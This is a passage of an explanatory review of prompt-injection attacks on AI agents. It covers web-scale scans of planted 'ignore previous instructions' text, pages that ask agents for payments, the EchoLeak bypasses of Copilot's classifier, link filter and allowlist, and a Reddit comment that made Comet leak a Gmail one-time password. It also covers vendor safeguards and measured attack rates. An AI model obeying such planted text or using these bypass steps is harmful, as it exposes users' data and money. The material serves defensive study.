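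Wang, Zhang and colleagues then built an attack that picks a harmful tool related to the user's task and adapts the wording to match. On GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5, it roughly doubled the 14.5% success rate of the best existing attack. On smaller models that the researchers ran themselves, the average success rate rose from 38.2% to 58.1%. The attack changed both the tool and the wording, so these results don't show which matters more. It also used information that a stranger wouldn't have, such as the tool the agent had just called.

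An injection's wording doesn't have to match the agent's task. The simulation template worked in 21 scenarios, forged markers worked for an attacker who couldn't see the user's request, and a promise that the agent can return to "the original task" suits any request. On GPT-5, a machine-optimised text written for many tasks did as well on average as texts written for a single task.

Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose harmful actions close to what the agent was already doing, such as marking an email as read while sorting the inbox. They left the effect of less related actions for later work, so the Arena can't show whether the simulation template would also work for those. A blind attacker can often guess a fitting action from where the text will appear.

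Sakib and colleagues tested a payload that tries to avoid the problem by presenting its extra step as part of the user's request, whatever that request is. It worked on most of the older models, but never on GPT-5.4 when it arrived in a tool's output.

### A hundred attempts at 0.5%

The lowest rate in the Arena, 0.5%, sounds reassuring until an attacker tries repeatedly. If every attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.995 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.61. The chance of at least one success is therefore

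1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

Successes against each model accumulated roughly linearly during the contest, so the models didn't become harder to beat as people kept trying. But attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who plants one text 100 times will usually have a much lower chance of success than 39%.

Success depends more on the text than on luck. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked again at least half the time. As an invented example, suppose 1% of texts work half the time on a certain agent and the rest never work, so the average success rate is 0.5%. Someone who plants 100 different texts has a 39% chance of at least one success. Someone who plants the same text 100 times has about a 1% chance, because that text is almost certainly one that never works. This also applies, less strongly, to 100 variations on one idea.

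Success also depends on the scenario, and contestants beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37. If they had spread their attempts evenly across scenarios, their success rate would have been about 1.4% in those 13 and zero in the rest. Then, even if each attempt in the 13 had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts on one scenario chosen at random would succeed only about 27% of the time.

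The 0.5% also comes mostly from practised attackers who could see each failure and change their approach, which a blind attacker can't do. But a blind attacker's text may reach many agents with different users, tasks and models. Their results will be less correlated than those of 100 attempts on one agent, so the calculation that treats attempts as independent fits this case better, after lowering the 0.5% to account for the attacker's ignorance and for agents that never read the page.

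## 2025 to 2026: injections found on the public web

Someone who puts instructions for AI systems on a public web page usually can't know which agents will read them or what those agents' users want. A crawler gathering training data, a search assistant and a browser agent comparing prices might all read the same page. A command to ignore previous instructions applies to all three, while a payload about the user's calendar would probably apply to none of them.

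Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how common such injections are. They searched for 3,963 phrases, including many variants of "ignore previous instructions", across 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They added records containing the same phrases from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet servers. After discarding false matches, they had 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts.

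Most of those 2,042 hosts came from the scanning services, so dividing 2,042 by 24.8 million would make injections look about seven times as common as they were. *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (trackr.live, 2026), a critical reading of the study, counts only the injections from Common Crawl, which were on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts. That is about one page in 124,000. An agent that opened pages at random would almost never meet an injection, but agents don't choose pages at random. The rate was lowest among the 10,000 most popular sites and rose sharply beyond rank 100,000, though job listings and shopping sites had higher rates even near the top of the ranking.

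### Text that browsers don't show

About 70% of the injections sat where a browser never displays them, such as in code comments, structured data for search engines, or HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page. Another 4,608 sat in ordinary page elements. When the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026, only 236 of these were visible. Another 2,703 were hidden, for example by matching the text's colour to the background or placing it outside the visible part of the page. Most of the others had disappeared.

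Headers held 51% of the injections, but that share describes this collection better than the web as a whole. Khodayari and colleagues accepted every header match without individual review, reasoning that such phrases hardly ever get into a header by accident. As trackr.live points out, the largest category therefore got the lightest check. The scanning services, Censys and Shodan, also supplied most of the hosts with injected headers, though not most of the pages. About 1,640 hosts had an injection in a header, and Common Crawl contributed only 285 hosts in total, so at least about 1,355 must have come from Censys or Shodan.

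*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a report by the security company Signals Corps, describes a later scan that found far fewer injections. The scan covered 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 snapshot, and found 7,959 sites that sent a header meant for AI systems. Most of these headers only pointed to another resource, such as a file that describes the site for AI tools. Thirty sites sent an injection, and 22 of those were pranks. A header can affect an agent only if the agent's fetching tool passes it to the model, and many tools may not.

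### The same few sentences

Most injections reused a stock sentence. Khodayari and colleagues replaced numbers and random strings with placeholders, then grouped injections that shared most of their words. This produced 363 templates, of which 54 covered 95% of the injections and 144 appeared only once. The most common template appeared 3,504 times on 2,722 pages. Many versions differed only in a noun, such as "tiger" on one page and "unicorn" on another.

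The researchers then used a language model to detect eight techniques in the wording and checked its labels by hand. An injection can use several of them.

| Technique | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding earlier instructions | 15,309 | 99% |
| Removing restrictions ("jailbreak" wording) | 6,694 | 44% |
| Authority or urgency | 2,864 | 19% |
| Restricting the format, language or style of the answer | 2,712 | 18% |
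| Addressing AI systems with a condition | 1,228 | 8% |
| Assigning a character to play | 325 | 2% |
| Forcing a specific phrase into the answer | 220 | 1% |
| Changing the model's identity | 95 | 1% |

Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases of this kind, so the 99% is weak evidence of how common such phrases are in injections overall. The search would miss a polite message in the user's name, like the one that did well on AgentDojo, unless the message also told the model to ignore something. The result does show that people still plant the 2022 command on live pages, although adding it to a payload no longer helps much against most recent models.

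The conditional wording was the simplest kind, an opening such as "if you are an AI". The category doesn't include conditions that depend on who the user is or on a later message. A narrower condition wouldn't help an author who wants to reach every AI reader.

Reuse on this scale could mean people share a toolkit. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a 2026 report by the security company Forcepoint, Sewani writes that shared templates suggest organised tooling. But Khodayari and colleagues found no evidence of coordination in a far larger collection. A well-known joke copied from site to site would leave the same pattern, and shared software might too. One header name, X-LLM, accounted for 1,022 injections on 1,017 hosts, almost exactly one per host, as a default setting would produce.

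### Pranks, defences and a few thefts

Two researchers grouped the injections by meaning and labelled each group with one or more purposes.

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
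| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtaining data | 13 | 10 |

Of the 13 injections meant to extract data, nine targeted the system prompt and four targeted secrets such as access keys. One of the 13 contained an instruction to email a copy of the model's prompt data along with a limerick about cheese. Google published its own Common Crawl scan in April 2026 and also found few attempts to steal data. The example it gave was a site author's experiment.

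Between 27% and 47% of the injections are defensive, meaning they were labeled as protecting content, detecting AI visitors, or both. The range is wide because an injection can have both labels. Some job advertisements tell any AI that writes an application to begin with a phrase that gives it away. A small group of 598 injections works as traps. One asks the reader to fetch a certain page and include the name of its model and the answer to a sum in the request, so that the site's owner learns what kind of program has visited. Site owners don't need to know the visitor's task, because following the instructions is enough to show that a model is reading.

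Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but much of it probably comes from site owners defending their pages. Of the 2,042 hosts, 1,864 are in the first row of the table and 1,795 are in the second, so at least 1,617 must have had both purposes. One injection tells the model to return random numbers and adds that anyone who trains on the site gives up their intellectual property. Google reports that one site owner directs AI readers to a page of text that never finishes loading, presumably to waste the visitor's resources.

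Where the injections appeared also suggests that site owners wrote many of them. About 78% were in the site's own content and 20% in content hosted on someone else's platform. Only 1.4% were in comments and other visitor contributions, the route that WASP and several other web-agent studies assume. Location doesn't prove authorship, because an intruder or a third-party plug-in can also change a site's own content.

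*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, reports that 14.2% of the injections in the company's monitoring data tried to destroy data. Khodayari and colleagues put only 1% of theirs in the category for destructive commands. The two collections come from different sources, and Unit 42 rates severity by the attacker's intent, regardless of the chance of success. It therefore rates a hidden comment that just says to delete a database as critical, although the comment could only work on an agent with database access and no safeguards. Unit 42's most common category was irrelevant output, at 28.6%.

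Labels also depend on who applies them. Sewani describes a hidden paragraph as a denial-of-service attack because it tells AI systems that the copyright owner forbids them to answer, and asks for a poem about corn instead. Someone else could read the same text as a blogger's objection to AI summaries. Another of the ten payloads asks for an API key, but it also tells the model not to reveal "the flag", the usual word for the answer to a hacking puzzle. It may be there to annoy people who let an AI solve the puzzle for them.

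Palo Alto Networks, Forcepoint, Zscaler and Signals Corps all sell products for detecting or blocking attacks on AI systems or the web pages that carry them, which is a reason for caution about their severity ratings. It is not a reason to doubt that the injected text exists, since the first three list the sites where they found it. Google develops some of the models that such text targets, so it may prefer a calmer account. It described the attacks as unsophisticated but predicted that they would soon become more numerous and more sophisticated.

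### Pages that ask agents for money

The most serious payloads on live pages are instructions to make payments. Sewani and Unit 42 both report an HTML comment that gives a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and the steps for confirming the payment. The comment doesn't refer to any user task, but it assumes an agent that can operate a payment page and is logged in to someone's account. Few agents that read the page will meet both conditions. Unit 42 also found pages with instructions to donate through a Stripe link, subscribe to a paid plan or buy a pair of running shoes.

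An attacker who can't learn an agent's task can build a page that attracts agents with a particular task. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, describes a fake documentation site for a Python package. The attacker filled the page with search keywords about installing the package and fixing its errors, so that most visitors would be developers or their agents. In hidden text, the attacker told agents that they could fix an error about a missing licence key by buying a licence for $3. The attacker repeated this claim in the page's structured data, which some agents may treat as more reliable than ordinary text.

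The attacker never saw the user's request but still wrote a payload that fits the context. The payment looks like a step in the work, much like the locked calendar that worked on GPT-5 in Hofer and colleagues' experiments. The low price probably helps too. The page also showed its payment options to human visitors, and its author had linked ten GitHub repositories to similar sites. One of those sites is the running-shoe page in Unit 42's report, so the two companies' sightings overlap.

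Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools, told it to help developers, set no spending limit and tested it on the page with 26 models. Four paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test ran in a sandbox with no real money and a payment tool that Zscaler had supplied, though the company calls the result "measurable real-world impact". The cryptocurrency address on the page had received payments, but they were larger than the page asked for, so they may have come from an earlier fraud.

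A second site imitated DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text used an ordinary override command and told models to rank the site first for DeBank-related searches. No model accepted the fake site when it could also see the real one. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one version of the test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another.

The most elaborate page in Unit 42's report promoted a fraudulent offer of "military glasses" and targeted AI systems that check advertisements. Its author could predict that the reader's task would be to check an advertisement, but not how the checker would extract text from the page. The page therefore contained 24 injection attempts, including invisible text, encoded text that a script decoded after a delay, instructions in several languages, and fragments that form a command only when joined. Even if a checker drops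 most of these, one may still reach the model. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed advertisement checker.

### Do models obey what people have planted?

Khodayari and colleagues randomly chose 100 different injections from their collection, each with a page that contained it, and had 13 models summarise the pages. Every model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The researchers read each answer to see whether the model had followed the injection and whether it had pointed it out.

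| Format of the page | Model followed the injection | Model failed to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The three smallest models, with up to 8 billion parameters, followed 8.0% of the injections in plain text and 4.2% across all formats. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, followed 0.6% across all formats, or five of 800 runs. The published rates imply that all five were among the 200 plain-text runs, so the closed models' rate on plain text was 2.5%.

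Khodayari and colleagues attribute the result to the information lost when HTML is converted to plain text. In HTML, a model can detect that a sentence is in a comment or in an element styled to be invisible, and may treat this as suspicious. After conversion, the hidden sentence looks like any other sentence on the page. Many applications convert pages to text before a model reads them.

The researchers warn that the low rates for HTML and raw responses don't show resistance, because long pages often exceeded a model's input limit and the run failed. But even without the failed runs, the rate would be about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses, still well below the rate for plain text. Another possible explanation is that some injections never reached the model in certain formats. For instance, only the raw response includes headers, and a snapshot of the rendered page may leave out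 hidden elements.

Models pointed out the injection in 838 runs and obeyed it in six of those. In some of the six, the model warned the user about the page but still gave the output specified in the injection, and in others it switched to German as instructed. When models answered without mentioning the injection, they obeyed it in about 2% of runs, so recognising an injection was associated with obeying less often. However, the stronger models recognised more injections, which may explain part of the difference.

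A model in this test could notice an instruction and still follow it. For example, it might recognize a request to write in German as out of place but consider it harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same gap between noticing and declining in the *BrowseSafe++* tests.

The test measured only how often planted text changes a summary, and it used no tools. Khodayari and colleagues expect that agents with tools could do better or worse. Choosing 100 different injections gave rare wordings the same weight as common ones, so the rates don't estimate what happens on a typical page with an injection.

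Andrews tested injected headers on Claude Code in October 2026. Ordinary tasks, such as checking whether a site was up, exposed the model to the headers. Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku noticed the headers and didn't act on them by default. When the user's request told the agent to follow the site's directions, it obeyed in 7 of 9 runs. In Saban's tests on mock websites, Sonnet 4.6 ignored planted payloads even when its system prompt told it to follow notices on the page. The results may differ because the permission came from the user in one test and the system prompt in the other, or because the injections asked for different things.

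### Is the number growing?

Google repeated its scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not report an estimate of how common such pages are, so the rise could mean a few dozen more pages or several thousand. Part of the rise could also come from changes in which pages Common Crawl visited.

The injections were mostly simple. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025 and concluded that attackers had not yet put them into production. Its analysts expect this to change as agents become more capable and attackers automate more of their work.

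Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of their Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Among the pages with an archived copy, 93% already had an injection three months before October 2025, 77% six months before and 66% a year before. About a third of these pages acquired their injection within the year. The method can't count pages that had an injection earlier and lost it, so this isn't a growth rate.

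### What the scans can't see

Most of these reports begin with a search for known phrases, which produces false matches and misses some injections. Articles about prompt injection quote the same commands, and Google found that such articles made up most of its initial matches. Google had its Gemini model judge whether each phrase was part of the document's story or out of place, and then had people check the results. The search also misses unfamiliar wording, most languages other than English, text inside images, and commands that are encoded or split up. Unit 42's advertisement page shows that people use these methods on live sites.

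Common Crawl skips pages that require a login or disallow crawling, so it contains little from the large social networks. Google has reserved social media for a separate study. Strangers can post on social media pages that other people's agents read, so the 1.4% share for visitors' contributions may be far too low for the web as a whole.

A site can also show agents content that it doesn't show a crawler. Andrews found 139 sites that sent a header recording whether they had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. This is harmless in itself, but a site that can identify AI bots can also send them different text. When Khodayari and colleagues reloaded their pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements were gone. They checked those pages by hand in a normal browser to see whether the owner had removed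 the text or the site was hiding it from automated browsers.

These scans do not cover documents that people send directly to a reader. According to Search Engine Journal, a May 2026 study of 196,682 résumés found hidden injections in roughly 1% of them, more than a thousand times the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found for web pages. Job applicants have a strong motive and can guess both the reader and the task. Search Engine Journal also reports that in February 2026 Microsoft found 31 companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons to get themselves into the memory of users' assistants. Those companies knew the assistant's task because their own button started it.

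## 2025 to 2026: hijacks and measured rates in deployed products

Text planted on a page or in an email does harm only if an assistant that somebody uses acts on it. Unlike most benchmark agents, these assistants can reach a real person's accounts, which helps the attacker, but they also have filters and permission requests that the companies selling them add around the model, which make attacks harder.

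In February 2025, Li, Zhou and colleagues argued in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* that an agent's memory, document search, web access and connections to other services make it much easier to attack than a language model on its own. They classified attacks by who the attacker is, what the attacker wants, where the planted text enters and how much the attacker can observe. They then attacked several popular open-source and commercial agents, and they describe these attacks as trivial to carry out and requiring no understanding of machine learning.

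Researchers published two hijacks of well-known products that summer. One fits this description, but the other took a good deal of expertise, though in web security rather than machine learning.

### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, a group of security researchers, found that an outsider could steal data from someone's Microsoft 365 Copilot session by sending them an email. The victim didn't have to click on anything. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study named after the attack, describes how the researchers got past four defences:

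1. Microsoft ran a classifier over incoming text to catch prompt injections. The researchers found wording that it let through.
2. Copilot removed suspicious links from its answers, because an attacker can have a model write stolen data into a web address. The filter missed a less common way of writing links in Markdown, the formatting language that chat assistants use.
3. A link still needs someone to click on it. An image doesn't, since the application fetches it automatically to display it, so the researchers put the data in the address of an image.
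4. The application would load content only from approved addresses. The researchers found an approved Microsoft Teams address that would fetch other addresses on request, so a Microsoft service delivered the stolen data to the outside server.

The attacker didn't need to know much about the user, because an instruction to pass on whatever is in Copilot's context works with almost any question, provided that Copilot draws on the email when it answers. But the method of getting the data out was specific to Copilot. The Teams address would have been useless against an assistant that didn't trust it, and finding it required studying how Copilot displays its answers.

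Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw before the researchers made it public in June 2025, and later analyses found no sign that anyone had used it against real victims. The case study's full title calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind in a production system, but the attack was a demonstration.

### A Reddit comment and a one-time password

Comet, an AI browser from the search company Perplexity, was much easier to hijack. Chaikin and Sahib published the attack in *Agentic Browser Security* in August 2025. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was then developing its own assistant to browse for the user.

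When a user asked Perplexity's Comet browser to summarise a page, it passed part of the page to its model without separating the user's instructions from the page's text, according to a report quoted by Willison (2025). Beebom's *Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions* describes a demonstration in which a planted Reddit comment made Comet fetch a one-time password from the user's Gmail and post it in the comment box.

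Of the two hijacks, the Comet one is far closer to what a blind attacker could do. Someone who leaves a comment on Reddit can't know who will read it. The attack needed a user who was logged in to Gmail and asked for something that made Comet read the page, but an attacker could reasonably guess that both would happen. The attacker also didn't need to look up Comet's tools, because a browser agent can do roughly what a person can do in a browser. Getting the data out was simple too, because the agent could post it on the same public page.

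According to ToolsLib, a software site, Brave reported the flaw on 25 July, and Perplexity put in an incomplete fix two days later. The flaw seemed to be fixed on 13 August, and Brave published its findings on 20 August, but later found that it was only partly fixed.

Brave's team then tried other AI browsers and hid instructions in screenshots where a person wouldn't see them. In a passage that Willison quotes, they call indirect prompt injection "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers". If you are signed in to your bank, they write, summarising a Reddit post could let an attacker steal your money. Perplexity's attempts to fix the flaw in its browser suggest that it was real, though Brave, as a competitor, has reasons to publicise such flaws. Brave's demonstration doesn't show how often the Reddit comment would have worked, or for how many different user requests.

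### Plain orders in newer products

Tests on products in 2025 and 2026 suggest that the simplest generic payloads now rarely work in coding agents. Szczepaniak and colleagues tried plain orders on real products, and Xie and colleagues tried a handwritten tool description. Neither approach succeeded more than 3% of the time.

Except in Comet, the payloads that worked relied on either a remark the user was likely to make later (the conditional orders) or earlier study of the product (the optimised tool descriptions and the Gemini calendar invitations). Comet did not effectively separate the user's words from the page's.

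All of these were demonstrations by researchers. Real attackers have planted payloads too, such as the fake documentation site set up to collect $3 from agents, but the agents that paid there were part of Zscaler's own test. Companies may not notice a hijack, or may not publish it if they do, which makes the absence of reported victims weaker evidence of safety.

### What companies put around the model

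The safeguards Anthropic has described for its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, include most of the defenses in common use. Some inspect what the agent reads, and others control what it does.

The first kind scans text before the model acts on it. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, a 2026 announcement, describes probes that check the results of tool calls, such as page content, for likely injections. If a probe detects one, the system warns the model to treat the text with suspicion and, if necessary, to check with the user. Anthropic trains both the model and the probes on a library of attacks, and adds to it any new attack that succeeds against a current model.

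Detection ought to work best against generic payloads. An attacker who posts the same sentence on thousands of pages gives defenders thousands of chances to collect it, while a payload that looks like a bill's own payment details is harder to tell from legitimate text. False alarms can severely disrupt the user's work. AgentDojo's injection detector, for instance, more than halved the share of user tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack.

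The second kind checks each action. In Claude in Chrome, a classifier compares the model's next action, such as opening a site or typing into a page, with the user's original request, and blocks the action if the two don't match.

This kind of check works because an attacker who doesn't know the user's task will usually ask for something unrelated to it, and the classifier is designed to detect that mismatch. An attacker who guesses the task can ask for a related action and may get through. The check also does little against a payload that only changes what the agent tells the user, since a distorted summary involves no unusual action. If the user's request is vague, such as "deal with my inbox", the classifier has little to compare an action with, so the system must either allow more actions or interrupt the user more often.

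### Asking the user, and taking tools away

Before Anthropic had this classifier, it relied more on users. Willison (2025) reports that in the August 2025 pilot, users chose which websites the extension could use, and the extension asked them before publishing, making purchases or sharing personal data. Anthropic didn't recommend the autonomous mode, in which the extension acted without asking.

Confirmation works against any payload, however it is worded, as long as the user reads and understands the request. But the user must stay nearby and judge each step, which removes much of the reason for having an agent, and people who approve many harmless requests may stop reading them. A request to send an email also doesn't always show that the address belongs to a stranger.

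The 2026 version of Anthropic's extension automatically approves actions it classifies as safe, unless the user turns this off. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now does the same by default, in what the company calls auto mode. This interrupts users less often, but they depend on a classifier for decisions they used to make themselves.

The strictest safeguard is to deny the agent the access it would need to do harm. Brave recommended keeping agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing and giving the agent as few permissions as possible. An agent that isn't logged in to Gmail can't read a one-time password there, even if a Reddit comment contains instructions to do so. But Anthropic advertises its extension partly for its ability to use the customer's existing logins to reach internal dashboards and supplier portals that have no other connection to Claude. Separating the agent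 from those accounts would prevent the attack but also remove the product's main advantage. Anthropic's enterprise plan offers a compromise by letting companies limit the extension to approved domains.

EchoLeak might have got past all of these permission checks, because the data left when the application loaded an image, with no email to approve or purchase to confirm. Closing this gap requires limiting what the application itself will fetch. Users lose some convenience, such as images from outside sources, but the defence doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

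### Anthropic's browser tests

Anthropic has published more attack success rates than the other large developers. In the August 2025 pilot, attacks on the extension in its autonomous mode succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining that releasing such an agent could be wise.

Three months later, Anthropic tested four models in its browser extension against an adaptive attacker, a program that tried and combined many techniques known to work. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. The table gives the success rate among attacks that the model encountered.

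| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | November 2025 safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards had barely helped, but the new ones stopped at least 80% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic wrote that an attack success rate of about 1% was still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune to prompt injection.

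Anthropic reported in its 2026 announcement that no attack in the original browser test succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5, even without probes or classifiers. It therefore retired the test and built a harder one from attacks by professional red-teamers. On the new test, attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 without safeguards and 16.7% with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025.

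The same model and safeguards let through 1.4% of attacks in the November test and about twelve times that share in the next. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic ran the November test without extended thinking (longer reasoning before the model answers) and has since changed how it grades attacks. But in November the safeguards stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and in the newer test they stopped almost none. The most likely explanation is that the probes had learned to recognise the kinds of attack in the older test. This is more worrying if attackers invent new wording than if they reuse the stock phrases that scans find on the web.

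Newer models did much better on the harder test. Without safeguards, 3.8% of attacks succeeded against Opus 5. With probes and the action classifier, none succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in scenarios that Anthropic rates as low in severity. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, according to Anthropic's system card, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on. Given what happened to the previous test, a score of zero may be due as much to the age of the attacks as to the model.

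### Fixed and adaptive attacks on the same model

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2 (released in November 2026), contains two tests that help separate the model's resistance from the attacker's effort.

The first uses Gray Swan's benchmark, which grew out of public contests like the one Dziemian and colleagues describe. It has 37 scenarios, and Gray Swan picked 1,804 attacks that had transferred well between models. The attacks are fixed, not adapted to the model under test. Anthropic left its injection-specific safeguards off. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 1, 10 or 15 attempts.

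| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were in computer use, where the success rate after 15 attempts was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0% in other tool use. The most resistant model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others had rates between 24% and 53%.

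The second test covers only coding agents and uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its attempts. Gray Swan trained it on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it against newer ones on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario.

| Model (with thinking) | Attempts that succeeded, no probes | Scenarios broken at least once, no probes | Attempts that succeeded, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
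|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 resisted the fixed attacks better than Opus 5 did, but an attacker that had practised on the scenarios hijacked Fable 5.1 more than three times as often as it hijacked Opus 5. The two tables also rank the models in opposite order for coding alone, where the fixed attacks had a 0.3% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 at least once in 15 tries and the practised attacker had a 9.26% chance on each try.

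The probes stopped almost 80% of the successful attempts on Fable 5.1, but they reduced the number of scenarios broken at least once only from 31 to 18. An attacker who can keep trying with feedback therefore regains much of the success the probes prevent, which a blind attacker can't do. In the card, Anthropic calls the second test deliberately permissive because real attackers usually don't know the deployment they are attacking and are more likely to be caught if they try repeatedly.

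An attacker who doesn't know the agent's task or tools is probably closer to the first table than to the second. Even the first table gives the attacker an advantage, because Gray Swan kept only attacks that had already worked on several models, and skilled contestants had written them for known target actions. The 0.1% for Fable 5.1 also includes runs answered by the older Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's filters for cybersecurity and biology sent it 23% of the runs, including about half of the coding runs. Attacks succeeded in four of the 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 answered itself and one of the 1,653 passed to Opus 4.8, so the substitution doesn't seem to have changed the rate.

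### Opus 5.5 and text that the user pastes

The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test it includes. The launch page, quoted in Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), adds that the model ties with Fable 5.1 for the lowest attack success rate of any model on Gray Swan's benchmark. However, the model has a weakness that none of these tests covers.

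But the summary also states that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their prompts. The technology site Digital Matters looked for the size of this regression and found neither a percentage nor a description of the test.

Pasting matters for generic payloads because it gives planted text the same priority as the user's instructions. An email that an agent fetches arrives as a tool result, which has the lowest priority. If an employee pastes the same email into the chat and asks for a summary, the email and the request both arrive as the user's message, and the model can tell them apart only by their wording. A recruiter who gives CVs to a model might well paste them in.

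The attacker needs very little knowledge here. Digital Matters gives the example of an application that tells the model to ignore the request above and describe the applicant as exceptionally qualified, an override command much like those of 2022. Product safeguards may also help less than usual, because Anthropic describes its probes as inspecting tool results, and pasted text isn't one. But a person has to choose and copy the text, so the attacker can't reach thousands of users with a single page, and many chats involve no tools that could do serious harm.

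### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI publishes less. VentureBeat, a technology news site, found only one prompt injection figure for GPT-5.5, a robustness score of 0.963 on a test of known attacks on one kind of tool use. GPT-5.4 had scored 0.998, and higher is better. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, the share that got through rose from 0.2% to 3.7%.

A score of 0.963 also gives little idea of what an attacker who can revise a payload would achieve. In *BrowseSafe++*, GPT-5.5 was far easier to hijack with revised injections than with unchanged ones.

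VentureBeat reports that for the earlier GPT-5.2, OpenAI published benchmark scores without separate rates for browsing, coding and other uses, and without showing how the rate grows with repeated attempts. The system card for the original GPT-5 mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing by over 400 outside testers. These figures are evidence of effort, but they don't measure how often attacks succeed.

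OpenAI has published research on instruction ranking that drew on an attack against its Atlas browser. According to The Decoder, the company admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Google calls Gemini 3 its most secure model yet, with increased resistance to prompt injections. According to VentureBeat, the model card reports improvements over earlier models but no absolute success rates. Anthropic's system card gives a rate of 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. PromptArmor, a security company, has tested the current-generation Gemini 4 Carbon with *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of attacks on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The attacks' goals include stealing data and installing ransomware. PromptArmor says this is the only known benchmark in which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. If so,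 the model resists the usual test attacks very well but can still be hijacked. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses.

### Why these figures don't share a scale

VentureBeat explained why OpenAI's score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 shouldn't be compared with the 31.5% that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.8. Subtracting OpenAI's score from 1 to get 3.7% doesn't make the two comparable, because the tests differed. OpenAI used known attacks, while Anthropic used an attacker that adapted to the model's responses across 129 browser environments, and measured the model without its product safeguards. Anthropic's test was therefore harder, which made its result look worse.

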